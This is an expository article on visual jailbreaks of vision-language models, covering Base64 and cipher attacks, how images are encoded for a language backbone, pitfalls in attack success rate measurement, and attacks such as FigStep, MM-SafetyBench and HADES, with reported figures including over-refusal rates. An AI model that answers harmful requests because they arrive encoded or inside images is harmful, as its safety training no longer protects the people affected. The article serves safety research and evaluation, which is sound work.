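# Visual jailbreaks and the coverage of safety training: does alignment learned on text extend to image inputs?

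## Mismatched generalization and how a language model receives images

A vision-language model is a language model that takes images as well as text and answers in text. Developers train these models to refuse harmful requests, and a jailbreak is an input that gets a model to answer a request it was trained to refuse. A visual jailbreak does this partly or entirely through an image. Research on visual jailbreaks grew out of earlier work on text-only jailbreaks, which is the source of most of its vocabulary and its main explanation of why jailbreaks exist.

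A language model first goes through pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing. In doing so it picks up languages, programming, file formats and much else that nobody set out to teach. Safety training comes later and covers a much narrower range of material. It uses examples and ratings, from people or from other AI models, to teach the model to refuse harmful requests. Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*, attribute this difference to how the data is collected, since developers can scrape pretraining data from the web while people have to produce safety data by hand. They expect images to widen the imbalance.

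### Two ways for safety training to fail

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) gives the standard account of how safety training fails. It proposes two failure modes, and most later work has kept its names for them.

Competing objectives is a failure in which a prompt brings a model's instruction-following into conflict with its training to refuse. One such attack told the model to begin its reply with a cheerful, willing phrase. The model complies because the phrase itself is harmless, and a refusal would then be an unlikely continuation. GPT-4 answered 22% of harmful requests under this attack, but only 6% when the researchers replaced the phrase with a plain greeting.

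Mismatched generalization occurs when a model's abilities extend to a kind of input that its safety training does not cover. A prompt can then succeed without putting any pressure on the model, as long as it comes in a form that the model can follow and that the safety examples never included. *From LLMs to MLLMs* (Wang, Long and colleagues, 2024) applies both explanations to models that accept images, and classifies pictures of written requests as cases of mismatched generalization.

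### The Base64 test

The best-known demonstration of mismatched generalization uses text encoded in Base64, a scheme that rewrites any data as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols so that it can pass through systems built for text. Hardly anyone can read Base64 at sight, though a programmer can decode it in a second. The web contains plenty of it, so a large model may well learn it in pretraining, but it is much less likely that anyone wrote refusal examples in Base64 for safety training.

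Wei and colleagues took 32 harmful requests, 16 from OpenAI's report on GPT-4 and 16 adapted from a collection of attacks that Anthropic gathered to test its models. They submitted each request in plain text and in Base64, and the Base64 version also asked for an encoded reply. They labeled every response by hand as a refusal, a harmful answer on the topic of the request, or unclear. They also asked each model one harmless question in Base64 to see whether it could follow the encoding.

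| Model | Answered, plain text | Answered, Base64 | Refused, Base64 | Unclear, Base64 | Harmless question in Base64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 3% | 34% | 66% | 0% | Correct |
| Claude v1.3 | 0% | 38% | 56% | 6% | Failed |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3% | 3% | 6% | 91% | Failed |

With 32 requests, 34% is eleven answers and 38% is twelve, so the difference between GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 is too small to be meaningful, unlike the increase both show over plain text. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the weaker model, answered one request in plain text and one in Base64, and 29 of its 32 Base64 outcomes were unclear because it could not read the encoding. That inability protected it from the attack, and GPT-4 became vulnerable when it gained the ability to read Base64.

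Two details complicate this result. Claude v1.3 failed the harmless question but still gave twelve harmful answers, so one control question is a poor guide to what a model can read. The result also depended heavily on requesting an encoded reply. When only the input was encoded, GPT-4 answered 9% of the requests and Claude v1.3 answered none. Wei and colleagues infer that a model's own first words help steer it toward a refusal, and that encoding the reply disrupts this. If so, part of the effect is closer to competing objectives than to mismatched generalization. A picture changes only the input, so the low figures for encoded input are arguably the closer precedent for images.

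Nor could the researchers see what was in either company's safety data. Their explanation is an inference from how the models behaved.

The argument about scale in "Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?" has held up fairly well. Larger models were not worse in every respect, since role-play attacks worked better on GPT-3.5 Turbo than on GPT-4. But each new ability gives safety training more to cover, and making the model larger does not by itself extend that coverage. The paper concludes that defenders may need "safety-capability parity", meaning safety mechanisms as sophisticated as the model they protect. For example, a filter that runs on a weaker model and cannot decode Base64 cannot flag a harmful request written in it, however well the filter works in English. The paper gives no method for achieving parity or for measuring whether a system has it.

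Results from later models support the part about abilities. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, tried 28 jailbreaks, 19 of them based on ciphers, on five of Anthropic's Claude models and measured how well the models still answered science questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its normal performance, while the much stronger Opus 4.6 lost 7.7% when allowed its maximum amount of reasoning, partly because stronger models could decode ciphers that Haiku could not. These figures don't measure refusal, but Rivasseau (2026), in *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning*, tested that as well. Newer models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI could learn an unfamiliar cipher from the prompt alone, and their safety training weakened or failed altogether when they used it, so an encoding no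 longer has to appear in the pretraining data to undermine safety training.

Still, an unfamiliar form does not always make a model more compliant. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. None could read Base64, but all four could read text in which look-alike characters replaced ordinary letters. Mistral-7B refused 38% of harmful requests in plain text and 91% when they were written with look-alike characters. Inputs outside the safety data can apparently make a model either more or less likely to refuse, so the effect has to be tested.

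### How an image reaches the language model

A language model processes text as long lists of numbers called vectors, not as letters. Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each. The model passes these vectors through many layers, in which each token can draw on information from others, and then produces probabilities for the next token.

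A vision-language model must represent a picture as vectors of the same length as those it uses for text. *Attention-Free and Lightweight Token Reduction for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) lists the three usual parts of such a model: a vision encoder, which turns the image into vectors; a projector, which converts those vectors to the form the language model takes as input; and the language model itself, often called the backbone.

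*Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives figures for how an image, such as a photograph of a bakery sign, reaches the language model in Google's Gemma 3.

1. The software resizes the photograph to 896 by 896 pixels and cuts it into square patches, 14 pixels on a side. That makes a grid of 64 by 64, or 4,096 patches. With three color values per pixel, each patch starts out as 588 numbers.
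2. The vision encoder, a network of about 417 million parameters, turns the patches into 4,096 vectors. Encoders of this type learn beforehand from pictures paired with captions, so their vectors carry information about what is in the picture as well as about color and edges.
3. Averaging over neighboring positions shrinks the grid to 16 by 16. The photograph is now 256 vectors, each standing for an area of about 56 by 56 pixels.
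4. A linear projection, a single matrix multiplication, maps each vector to the width of the backbone's own token vectors.
5. The 256 results go into the prompt alongside the vectors for the user's typed question, and the backbone processes the whole sequence and writes its answer one text token at a time.

The encoder turns an image into vectors x₁, …, x_N, and the projector P maps each one to zᵢ = P(xᵢ). The backbone then estimates the probability of each answer token given z₁, …, z_N, the text of the prompt and the answer so far. It produces no image tokens. *ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report* (2026) explains that training leaves the image positions out of the prediction error, so the model learns to predict only text.

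The projected vectors do not have to match the vector of any word. If the bakery sign reads "fresh bread", the backbone may transcribe it correctly even though the token "bread" appears nowhere in its input. A program that searches the typed prompt for "bread" will not find it.

Designs differ in how early image and text vectors can interact. Brown, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding*, call the first layer where this can happen the fusion boundary. In their models, image tokens exchange information in both directions, and each text token can draw on everything before it, including the image. Some recent models have no vision encoder and feed image patches almost directly into the backbone. In a comparison with equal compute, these encoder-free models were worse than models with encoders at answering questions about images, especially when the task required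 reading text or charts. Because reading needs fine detail, the team also increased the number of image tokens per picture from 256 to 1,024 for final tuning.

### Images added late and images from the start

Models also differ in when they learn to handle images. In late fusion, developers teach a finished language model to use images. LLaVA, an early open model, is the usual example, and *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026) describes the approach as a thin projector feeding a language model whose own parameters stay fixed. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL also began with an existing language model and a separately trained encoder, but its developers then trained all the parts together on questions about images, according to *A failure of Imagination* (2026).

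In early fusion, the model learns from both text and images from the first step of pretraining, or close to it. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026) names Kimi K2.5, Llama 4 and Gemini as examples and describes the field as shifting toward this approach. The terms vary in meaning between papers. *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models* (2025) applies "late fusion" to models with a separate vision encoder even when all the parts train together from scratch.

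Liew, Suzuki and Tokui (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion*, compared early and late fusion using a fixed amount of data. Early fusion better preserved a model's performance on text, while late fusion gave better predictions of image captions, an advantage that shrank as models grew. They also estimated how much training on text helps with image data. For predicting captions, a token of plain text was worth about 1.3% of a token of caption data. For web pages that mix writing and pictures, plain text was worth at least as much as the mixed data itself. So the transfer from text to images can be almost nil or nearly complete, depending on how closely the image data resemble ordinary writing. The study measured prediction error in small models, of at most 3.5 billion parameters, and did not test refusals.

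The timing of fusion does not by itself determine whether safety training covers images. A late-fusion model may have finished its safety training before it processed any images. An early-fusion model has processed images throughout pretraining, but its developer may or may not have included them in the safety training that followed.

### What an attack success rate measures

Most evidence about jailbreaks is reported as an attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that a judge rates as answered under an attack. The judge may be a person, a search for refusal phrases, or another language model with a scoring guide. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) stress in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that the rate counts requests, regardless of how many attempts were made on each. Many studies try a request k times and record a success if any attempt works, which is called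 best-of-k sampling.

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of p = 1%. The success rate is 1% with one attempt and about 60% with 90, though the attack itself is no better. The increase also depends on how successes are spread across requests. If a model always answers one request in a hundred and never answers the other 99, the success rate is 1% after one attempt and still 1% after 90.

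The effect is large in practice. Chouldechova and colleagues put 160 published test requests to Llama 2 7B without any jailbreak, 50 times each and with highly random sampling. For 83% of the requests, at least one response counted as a success. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier study had scored 88% on the same model, with a slightly different judge. Some of the requests were barely harmful (one asked for tips on using adult dating apps), which raises the success rate of every method, including plain repetition.

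A judge's mistakes do not cancel out. If α is the true success rate, the expected measured rate is the judge's true positive rate times α, plus its false positive rate times (1 − α). If a model actually answers 2% of requests, and a judge catches 90% of harmful answers but wrongly flags 10% of everything else, the measured rate is 11.6%, of which 9.8 percentage points are false positives. This is why *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) reports false positives separately from overall accuracy when it compares judges.

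Misunderstandings are a particularly common source of false positives. Nguyen and colleagues translated harmful requests into languages with little training data and scored the replies in several ways. A search for refusal phrases gave an attack success rate of 96.0%, while a language model that checked whether the reply was specific and convincing gave 2.7%. When the researchers read 50 of the replies, they found that 31 had merely translated the request back into English, without refusing it or helping with it.

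Counting misunderstandings as safe behavior causes the opposite error. Suppose a model receives 100 photographs of handwritten requests, answers 20, refuses 30 and misreads 50. Its attack success rate is 20%, but only 30 of the 80 failed attacks were refusals, and the model answered 40% of the requests it could read. Clearer photographs would raise the attack success rate without any change in the model's safety training.

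Refusals can also mislead, since a model may refuse anything in an odd format. To check for this, Zhang and colleagues applied the same alteration to harmful requests and to harmless ones on matching topics. In plain text, Llama-3.1-8B refused 92% of the harmful requests and 10% of the harmless ones. With look-alike characters, it refused 99% of both. Qwen2.5-7B refused 91% of the harmful requests and 30% of the harmless ones with those characters, so its refusals still separated the two to a fair degree, but a test with only harmful requests would have ranked it as less safe than Llama. The test format was partly responsible, because most of the narrowing in Llama's gap between harmful and harmless refusals appeared as soon as the researchers put unaltered text inside the attack's usual wrapper.

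A test of image inputs therefore needs harmless requests in the same visual form and a check that the model could read the picture. *Blind, Not Weak* (2026) studies disguised requests to vision-language models. It checks whether the model can restate the original request, and it treats replies that only echo the request or answer a different question as a separate problem for the judge.

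## Why safety training may not cover image inputs

A coverage gap is a set of inputs that a model understands but on which its safety training has little effect. The argument for expecting coverage gaps in image inputs has four premises.

1. People can put the same request to a model in several forms. They can type it, show it as text in a picture, depict its subject, or split it between a picture and a question.
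2. Pretraining teaches vision-language models to understand all of these forms.
3. Safety training consists mostly of text examples.
4. Refusal learned from text does not reliably carry over to the other forms.

If all four are true, a model will answer some requests in pictures that it refuses in words.

To illustrate the first premise, suppose a developer has trained a model to refuse any request for help with making lasagna. A user can type "How do I make lasagna?", photograph a note with that question on it, upload a picture of a lasagna and ask for the steps, or upload a photograph of pasta sheets, sauce and cheese and ask what order to stack them in. The last request doesn't name or show a lasagna, but any cook would know the user was making one.

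The closest published argument to this one comes from Peláez-González and colleagues, who reason that a model's behavior becomes unpredictable on inputs its safety examples don't cover. *One Modality to Forget Them All* (2026) states more definitely that models inherit safety from the backbone and that images open routes that text-based safety training does not cover. The more cautious claim is easier to defend because unpredictable behavior includes refusing too much, as some text models did when given look-alike characters.

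### What pretraining and safety training include

The second premise has strong support, at least for text in pictures. According to *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), Alibaba's Qwen3-VL, a family of open models, trained on about 30 million samples of real-world text in images and roughly 30 million synthetic ones that added 29 languages. The largest model scored 97.1 out of 100 on a standard test of answering questions about documents. Training also included captioned photographs and web pages that mix writing with pictures. When the developers assembled visual math problems for reasoning practice, they discarded every problem a text-only model could solve. The remaining problems required combining the picture with the question, the same skill needed for the lasagna ingredients.

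The leading models in the same comparison did poorly on abstract visual puzzles. The best of them scored 34.4% on one test of visual logic. A request that depends on solving such a puzzle may fail because the model doesn't understand what the user wants.

The third premise is harder to check because developers publish little about their safety data. About two thirds of the 1.2 million samples in Qwen3-VL's supervised fine-tuning included images or video. The developers describe removing samples that could lead to harmful content, which does not by itself teach a model to refuse, and they describe no set of examples for teaching it to refuse harmful images.

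Public collections of image safety data are small. *Rethinking Bottlenecks in Safety Fine-Tuning of Vision Language Models* (2025) lists about 2,000 safety examples in VLGuard, a widely used set, and introduces another set with 4,000. Qwen3-VL's training data included some 30,000 times as many samples for reading text in images as VLGuard has safety examples.

That ratio may not mean much, because a small training set can evidently improve safety a lot if it contains the right examples. Lee, Shu and Xiong (2026), in *Compositional Unalignment*, trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on only 1,400 examples, half of them harmless. They then tested it on pictures and questions that are harmless separately but not together. Safe answers rose from 26.3% to 69.5%, while over-refusal (refusal of harmless requests) rose from 0.2% to 7.0%. Lee and colleagues warn that a score based on outputs cannot show how robust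 the improvement is.

Some developers do include images in safety training. *Phi-3 Technical Report* (2024) describes Microsoft's use of both text and in-house image sets for Phi-3.5-Vision. Microsoft did something similar with public datasets for a later model, which scored 1.4% for text and 4.5% for images on automated safety tests, according to *Phi-4-reasoning-vision-15B Technical Report* (2026). These scores are apparently rates of unsafe answers, though different test questions could explain some of the gap.

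Safety training may be mostly text for some models but not for others, and a developer that includes images may still choose the wrong ones. *ContraSafe-VL* (2026) identifies two opposite errors. Models sometimes overlook visual details that make a question dangerous, and sometimes read too much into sensitive-looking pictures. The paper proposes training on the same question with different images, so that the right answer depends on the picture. A model trained only on alarming pictures could learn to refuse them and still fail to recognize a dangerous question about an ordinary kitchen.

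### Why refusal might carry over anyway

The best reason to doubt the fourth premise is that image and text vectors pass through the same backbone. If a model can transcribe "How do I make lasagna?" from a photograph, some of its layers must contain much of the information the typed question would have supplied. A model that refuses a typed request because of its meaning should therefore also refuse a photograph of that request, even if its safety training included no photographs.

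Training on text can improve performance on images. One stage of Qwen3-VL's training used only text, and its developers found that the model also got better at reasoning about pictures. *SEA-Guard* (2026) reports a similar result for safety judgments. Its guard model, which classifies content as safe or unsafe, was trained without visual safety data but still beat competing models in six of seven tests on images with text. However, a guard model only has to recognize harm, while a chat model also has to refuse the request.

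Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, where they gave ten open models harmful requests in several forms. Refusal rates ranged from 62% to 100% when the request appeared as text in an image, accompanied by a neutral question, and from 10% to 93% when a harmful picture replaced the text.

For seven of the ten models, the refusal rate for text in images was within five percentage points of the rate for typed requests. The other three refused text in images 12 to 18 points less often. Small differences mean little because the accompanying questions differed. Still, the fourth premise looks wrong for rendered text in most of these models, though it looks much more plausible for pictures.

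### Four regions with different risks

Of the four regions, rendered text is therefore the least likely to fall outside safety training in current models, because reading it largely converts the request back into words. *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality* (Azulay, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) notes that attacks using typographic images, which contain mainly rendered text, appear to be losing effectiveness against frontier models.

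When a picture conveys a request through objects and scenes instead of text, the model has to identify the subject, infer what the user wants and judge whether that is harmful. InternVL3.5-8B, one of the ten models, refused 89% of harmful requests shown as text and 58% of those shown as pictures. Misreading may account for some of the drop, because a picture is usually less specific than a sentence and a model may see a harmless activity in it. The judge in that study had only two labels, refusal and compliance, so a harmless answer to a misread picture counted as compliance.

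In the third region, the image and text are harmful only in combination. In an example from Lee and colleagues, a user with cold hands asks for the warmest place to put them and attaches a picture of an open fire. Neither the question nor the picture states the danger, so the model has to infer it. Models can also infer meaning from context within a picture. When Azulay and colleagues replaced a revealing object or word in an image, models could still recover the original from its surroundings.

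A failure of this kind could have little to do with vision. A model might give the same bad advice if a user typed the question about cold hands and added that there was a fire in the room. Researchers need to test that typed version before they can attribute the failure to images, and the 26.3% figure for Qwen2.5-VL-7B has no text-only result to compare with.

The fourth region consists of pixel patterns unlike any natural image, and the argument fits it worst. An optimised image has pixels that an algorithm has adjusted to change a model's output. It may contain nothing a person could read as a request, and the harmful question may accompany it in plain text. Pretraining taught the model to understand the question, but hardly taught it to understand the pattern. Wang and colleagues nevertheless class such images as mismatched generalization, while Peláez-González and colleagues put adversarial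 attacks in a separate category, lack of robustness. The separate category seems better, because an optimised image may work without conveying any meaning.

Other classifications group threats from different regions together. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) sorts threats by where they enter the system: through one type of input, through the mapping between image and text, or through their fusion. Rendered requests and optimised images can both enter through a single input, so both fall into the first category. This helps in deciding where to put a defense, but not much in deciding whether a model understood a request and failed to refuse it.

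A coverage gap can also come from the form of the output, so safety training could cover every kind of image and still leave a gap. In *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models*, Shayegani, Krishna and colleagues (2026) built 15,401 pairs of harmful requests about images. One request in each pair asked for an answer in words, and the other asked the model to mark a point or draw a box. Averaged across five models, the refusal rate was 31 to 59 percentage points lower for requests to mark or draw, depending on the subject. Safety instructions in the system prompt did not eliminate the difference.

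### Three factors in a successful attack

An attack succeeds only if the model works out the request, does not refuse it, and gives a useful answer. With R for recovering the request, A for not refusing, and U for a useful answer:

P(success) = P(R) × P(A | R) × P(U | R, A)

A coverage gap exists when a model is less likely to refuse a request it has recovered from an image than the same request given as text.

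Suppose a developer improves the lasagna-refusing model's vision, and its answers to users' photographs of handwritten requests become no more or less useful.

| Invented case | Recovers the request | Does not refuse, if recovered | Useful, if answered | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak vision | 40% | 50% | 80% | 16% |
| Better vision, refusal unchanged | 90% | 50% | 80% | 36% |
| Better vision, refusal improves | 90% | 10% | 80% | 7.2% |

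In the second case, the model can read more notes but is no better at refusing them, so attacks succeed more than twice as often. This resembles the move from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 on Base64. In the third case, clearer vision gives the backbone something close to the typed question, and the refusals it learned from text take effect. Better vision lowers the success rate only if the model answers fewer than about 22% of the requests it reads (0.40 × 0.50 / 0.90).

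A falling success rate is ambiguous because the model may be refusing more requests or misunderstanding more of them. To distinguish these, Azulay and colleagues had three judge models label each response as a refusal, a misunderstanding, a partial answer or a full answer. The judges agreed unanimously on 84.3% of 3,975 responses. Of their disagreements, 35.4% were between misunderstanding and a full answer, compared with 3.8% between refusal and a full answer. Judges are evidently better at identifying refusals than at deciding whether an answer addresses the hidden request.

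A refusal may not show whether the model understood the request, and the model may also refuse when asked separately to transcribe or describe the image. Researchers also need to compare images and text on the same requests, because a model that recovers only the mildest requests from a set of pictures may answer a larger share of them simply because they are mild.

### Rival explanations

Even a high value for the middle factor would not prove that safety data failed to cover images, since at least four other causes could produce it. One is competing objectives. Many image attacks include firm instructions to complete a task, and those instructions might be why the model complies. We cannot tell which cause is responsible from the labels in the literature. Wang and colleagues classify a question about how to make a pictured product as a competing-objectives attack, though it could just as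 well exploit safety training's weak coverage of depicted objects.

An image jailbreak may work because the instructions around the image pressure the model to comply, or because safety training doesn't fully cover image inputs. An experiment can separate these explanations by putting the same instructions around a typed version of the request. If the instructions raise compliance equally for the typed version, the pressure is responsible. If the image version still gets more answers, or if it works with a neutral question, a gap in coverage becomes the more likely explanation. Azulay and colleagues made a similar comparison with requests encoded in symbols, giving the model a key and telling it to decode the message first. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 40.9% of the requests when the symbols and key were images and 10.7% when they were text. Both versions used the same prompting strategy, so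 its pressure alone is unlikely to explain the difference, though the model might have found one version easier to decode.

A second competing explanation is that visual training damages existing safety behavior. It changes the model's parameters, and some experiments find that this can weaken refusals the backbone already had. If so, the model should refuse harmful text-only requests less often than its original backbone does, whereas a coverage gap would leave those refusals intact. *SafeMT* (2025) found that every model it tested except Llama-3.2-90B-Vision behaved more safely on text-only questions than on versions with images. Damage that affected both kinds of input equally could not explain this difference, because each model had the same parameters in both tests.

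*Bootstrapping LLM Robustness for VLM Safety via Reducing the Pretraining Modality Gap* (2025) argues that adding vision disrupts the backbone's safety, and links this to the distance between image and text representations. If refusals fail because image vectors land in an unfamiliar part of the backbone's input space, the original refusal behavior may be undamaged. The distance then seems to help explain why safety training on text doesn't cover images, rather than being a competing explanation.

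A third possibility is that a complicated input distracts the model, leaving it less capacity to judge harm. If so, adding an irrelevant picture to a typed harmful request should reduce refusals, and a more complicated picture should reduce them further. *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) offers slight support. In its tests, Gemini 2.5 Flash refused 1.06% of one set of moral dilemmas when they were presented as text and 0.51% when they were presented as images. Because both rates are so low, the result is weak evidence about harmful requests. The images also contained the dilemmas themselves, so a gap in safety training's coverage of images could have caused the same drop.

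Better-controlled tests, however, show that adding an image can make models refuse more often. In *The Uncontrolled Variable*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) attached a blank image to harmless typed requests that sounded harmful. Claude Sonnet 4.6's refusal rate rose from 12% to 63%, and two of the three other commercial models also refused far more often. A line drawing had a similar effect. With harmful requests, the blank image lowered the attack success rate by 5 to 18 percentage points. The added length was not the cause, at least in Qwen3-VL-8B, which refused more often with the blank image but not with filler text of about the same length.

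The researchers did not test complex photographs, which matter most for the distraction account. Li, Zhang and colleagues tested safe ones. Qwen2.5-VL-7B refused 90.7% of typed harmful requests with no image, 90.9% with a safe photograph and 76.9% with a harmful picture. Safe photographs did not lower the refusal rate, so distraction by photographs in general cannot explain the drop, though particular pictures might still distract or mislead the model. Some models become more cautious when they receive any image, which can hide a coverage gap. A fair comparison would therefore put a request inside an image in one test and type it beside a blank image in the other.

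The fourth rival explanation, which applies mainly to optimised images, is that neural networks are fragile in general. An algorithm that can adjust thousands of pixels can often find a combination that produces a wrong output. The same methods can force errors unrelated to refusal. Li, Zhao and colleagues cite images that make a model write text of the attacker's choosing and others designed to keep it from ending its answer.

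Random noise and retraining can both help tell fragility from a coverage gap. If refusals weaken because unfamiliar patterns fall outside the safety data, random noise of the same strength should weaken them too, whereas if the model is fragile, only the optimised pattern should. Retraining the model on refusal examples that include optimised images should close a coverage gap for new images of the same kind. A fragile model may learn to refuse with every image in that training set and still fail when the attacker runs the algorithm again to make a new one.

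## Attacks that put a request into a readable image

Many visual jailbreaks use images that a person could also understand. The harmful meaning may be in written words, in pictured objects, in the activity a scene shows, or spread across several parts of a composite image. Almost all of these attacks also change the typed prompt, so it is hard to tell how much the image contributes.

### Requests written as text

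*FigStep* (Gong, Ran et al., 2023) introduced an attack that several later studies use as a baseline. The attack puts the harmful request in an image as text and adds a typed prompt, harmless by itself, that asks the model to carry out the task in the picture.

The FigStep team used GPT-4 to write 500 test questions on ten topics that OpenAI and Meta restrict, checked them by hand, and tried them on six open models. People read all the responses and counted the attack as successful on a question if any of five attempts produced a prohibited answer. FigStep's average success rate was 82.5%, compared with 44.8% for typed questions.

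CogVLM inflates that difference. Its rate rose from 8.2% with typed questions to 87.0% with images, but the typed rate is low mainly because CogVLM handled those questions badly, often replying that the image didn't mention the subject when there was no image. Without CogVLM, the averages are 81.6% with images and 52.1% with typed questions.

The clearest case is a version of MiniGPT-4 built on Meta's Llama 2, which had been through extensive safety training. On seven topics such as fraud and malware, it answered 5.1% of typed questions and 76.9% of questions shown in images. On the other three topics (legal, financial and health advice), it answered 67.3% of typed questions, so there was much less safety behavior to bypass.

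Gong and colleagues also tested parts of the attack separately, on 50 of the questions:

| What the model received | LLaVA-1.5 | MiniGPT-4 | CogVLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original question, typed | 32% | 18% | 10% |
| FigStep's request and task instruction, both typed | 60% | 30% | 0% |
| Original question in an image, with a typed request to answer it | 0% | 26% | 4% |
| FigStep's image with no typed text | 4% | 34% | 0% |
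| Full FigStep attack | 92% | 90% | 82% |

The study's best evidence for a coverage gap comes from comparing the second and last rows, which are nearly matched because the model gets the same request and task in both. Moving the request into an image raised the success rate by 32 percentage points for LLaVA-1.5 and 60 for MiniGPT-4.

The third row doesn't fit the simplest version of that idea. If safety training didn't apply to text in images at all, LLaVA-1.5 should have answered plain questions in images at least as often as typed ones, but it answered none of them. Gong and colleagues suggest that a direct question triggers a refusal more easily than a task the model has to continue. If they are right, the wording of the task explains much of the attack's success, and LLaVA-1.5 could already refuse some requests in images. The success rates don't distinguish refusals from misunderstandings,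 though, so the model may instead have failed to follow the prompt.

To explain the attack, the team compared the models' internal representations of harmful and harmless questions. They plotted each prompt's last-layer vector with t-SNE, which reduces long vectors to points on a plane while trying to keep similar ones close together. In LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4, typed harmful and harmless questions formed separate groups, even with FigStep's task instruction around them. When the questions were in images, the groups overlapped.

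In the version published at AAAI 2025, Gong and colleagues attribute the attack's success to "the deficiency of safety alignment for visual embeddings". They mean that the image vectors carry the text's meaning to the backbone but lack the features that let the backbone tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

The maps are only suggestive, because a two-dimensional map can hide differences that exist in the full vectors, and Gong and colleagues did not alter the vectors to see whether refusals returned. CogVLM is also an exception to the pattern, since its harmful and harmless questions overlapped in every format, including plain typed text. Gong and colleagues attribute this to the tight coupling of its vision and language parts, but its poor understanding of typed questions could also be a reason.

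FigStep now rarely works on the leading commercial models. Chen, Dawoud and colleagues found in *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?* (2026) that, with one attempt per request, it succeeded 0% of the time on GPT-4o and 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5. It still succeeded 73% of the time on GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking, an open reasoning model.

### Pictures of the subject

A picture of a request's subject might have the same effect as written words. In *MM-SafetyBench*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) started with 300 harmful questions and gave them to LLaVA-1.5 with either a related or an unrelated photograph. The model answered about 5.1% of questions on illegal activity and 2.3% of those on hate speech when the photographs were unrelated, and considerably more when they were related.

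Liu and colleagues hypothesize that a related picture activates the part of the model that connects images to text, which developers usually train without safety examples. With an unrelated picture, they suggest, the backbone determines the response and the model refuses. They inferred this from the model's answers and did not examine its internals.

The full benchmark has 1,680 questions in 13 categories. Each comes with three images: a generated picture of the question's key phrase, the phrase as rendered text, and a combination of the two. The typed question no longer names its subject but refers to the image, as a user might ask how to make "this dish" instead of lasagna.

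LLaVA-1.5-7B answered 41.0% of the original questions without an image, 45.4% with a generated picture, 71.5% with rendered text and 72.1% with both. Five categories, covering politics and professional advice, distort these averages because the model answered about 88% of those questions when typed. The other eight categories show the effect more clearly:

| Input to LLaVA-1.5-7B | All 13 categories | Eight categories excluding politics and advice |
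|---|---|---|
| Typed question | 41.0% | 11.4% |
| Generated picture | 45.4% | 16.1% |
| Rendered text | 71.5% | 55.2% |
| Picture and rendered text | 72.1% | 55.6% |

Generated pictures therefore had little effect by themselves, even though the hypothesis was about related pictures. They may have been too vague. The typed question no longer named its subject, so the model had to work out from the picture what the user wanted, and its failures to do so could have offset any drop in refusals.

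Liu and colleagues accounted for this problem by measuring refusals separately from successful attacks. LLaVA-1.5 hardly ever refused. Another open model, IDEFICS, appeared safe mainly because its answers were unrelated to the question.

Recent defenses bring the attack success rate on the benchmark close to zero, according to *Evolving Contextual Safety in Multi-Modal Large Language Models via Inference-Time Self-Reflective Memory* (2026). Wu, Cheng and colleagues found in *Reading Scene States* (2026) that attacks of this kind had an average success rate of 19.0% on eight recent models.

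Li, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Images are Achilles' Heel of Alignment*, tried to make the images themselves more harmful. Before building their attack, they ran a control in which they kept 750 typed harmful instructions unchanged and varied only the image.

| Model | No image | Blank image | Harmful photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 26.1% | 54.1% | 68.1% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 2.8% | 8.8% | 23.5% |
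| Gemini Pro Vision | 0.0% | 23.3% | 30.7% |
| GPT-4V | 4.8% | 3.9% | 7.2% |

Changes in wording cannot explain these differences. A blank image, which has no content to understand, accounts for two thirds of LLaVA-1.5's increase, so much of the effect must have come from the presence of an image, whatever it showed. Newer commercial models can react in the opposite way. In tests by Zhang, Feng and colleagues, a blank image made most of them refuse more often.

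Li, Guo and colleagues also argue that visual training weakens the backbone's safety, and that training more of the backbone's parameters does more harm. With harmful photographs, the fully trained LLaVA-1.5 answered 68.1% of requests, compared with 62.8% for a version trained by adjusting only a small set of added parameters. If visual training had damaged refusals in general, LLaVA-1.5 should also have answered more harmful requests without an image, yet it answered slightly fewer than its original backbone (26.1% against 28.9%).

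HADES moves the harmful word from the typed instruction into a typographic image. It then adds a generated picture, which other models revise over several rounds to make it look more harmful. For open models, it also adds an optimised image. The headline success rate of 90.3% on LLaVA-1.5 includes the optimised image, and the rate without it was 78.5%. HADES reached 71.6% on Gemini Pro Vision and 15.1% on GPT-4V, also without an optimised image.

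Because HADES also changes the typed request, its total effect can't be credited to images alone. To measure that change separately, the researchers first typed the complete instruction beside an image of the harmful word, then replaced the typed word with a reference to the image. Gemini Pro Vision's rate rose from 34.4% to 51.3%, while LLaVA-1.5's fell from 65.6% to 58.1%. The team suggests that LLaVA-1.5 often misread the image and took the request for something harmless. If so, poor reading protected the weaker model, as it did in the Base64 test.

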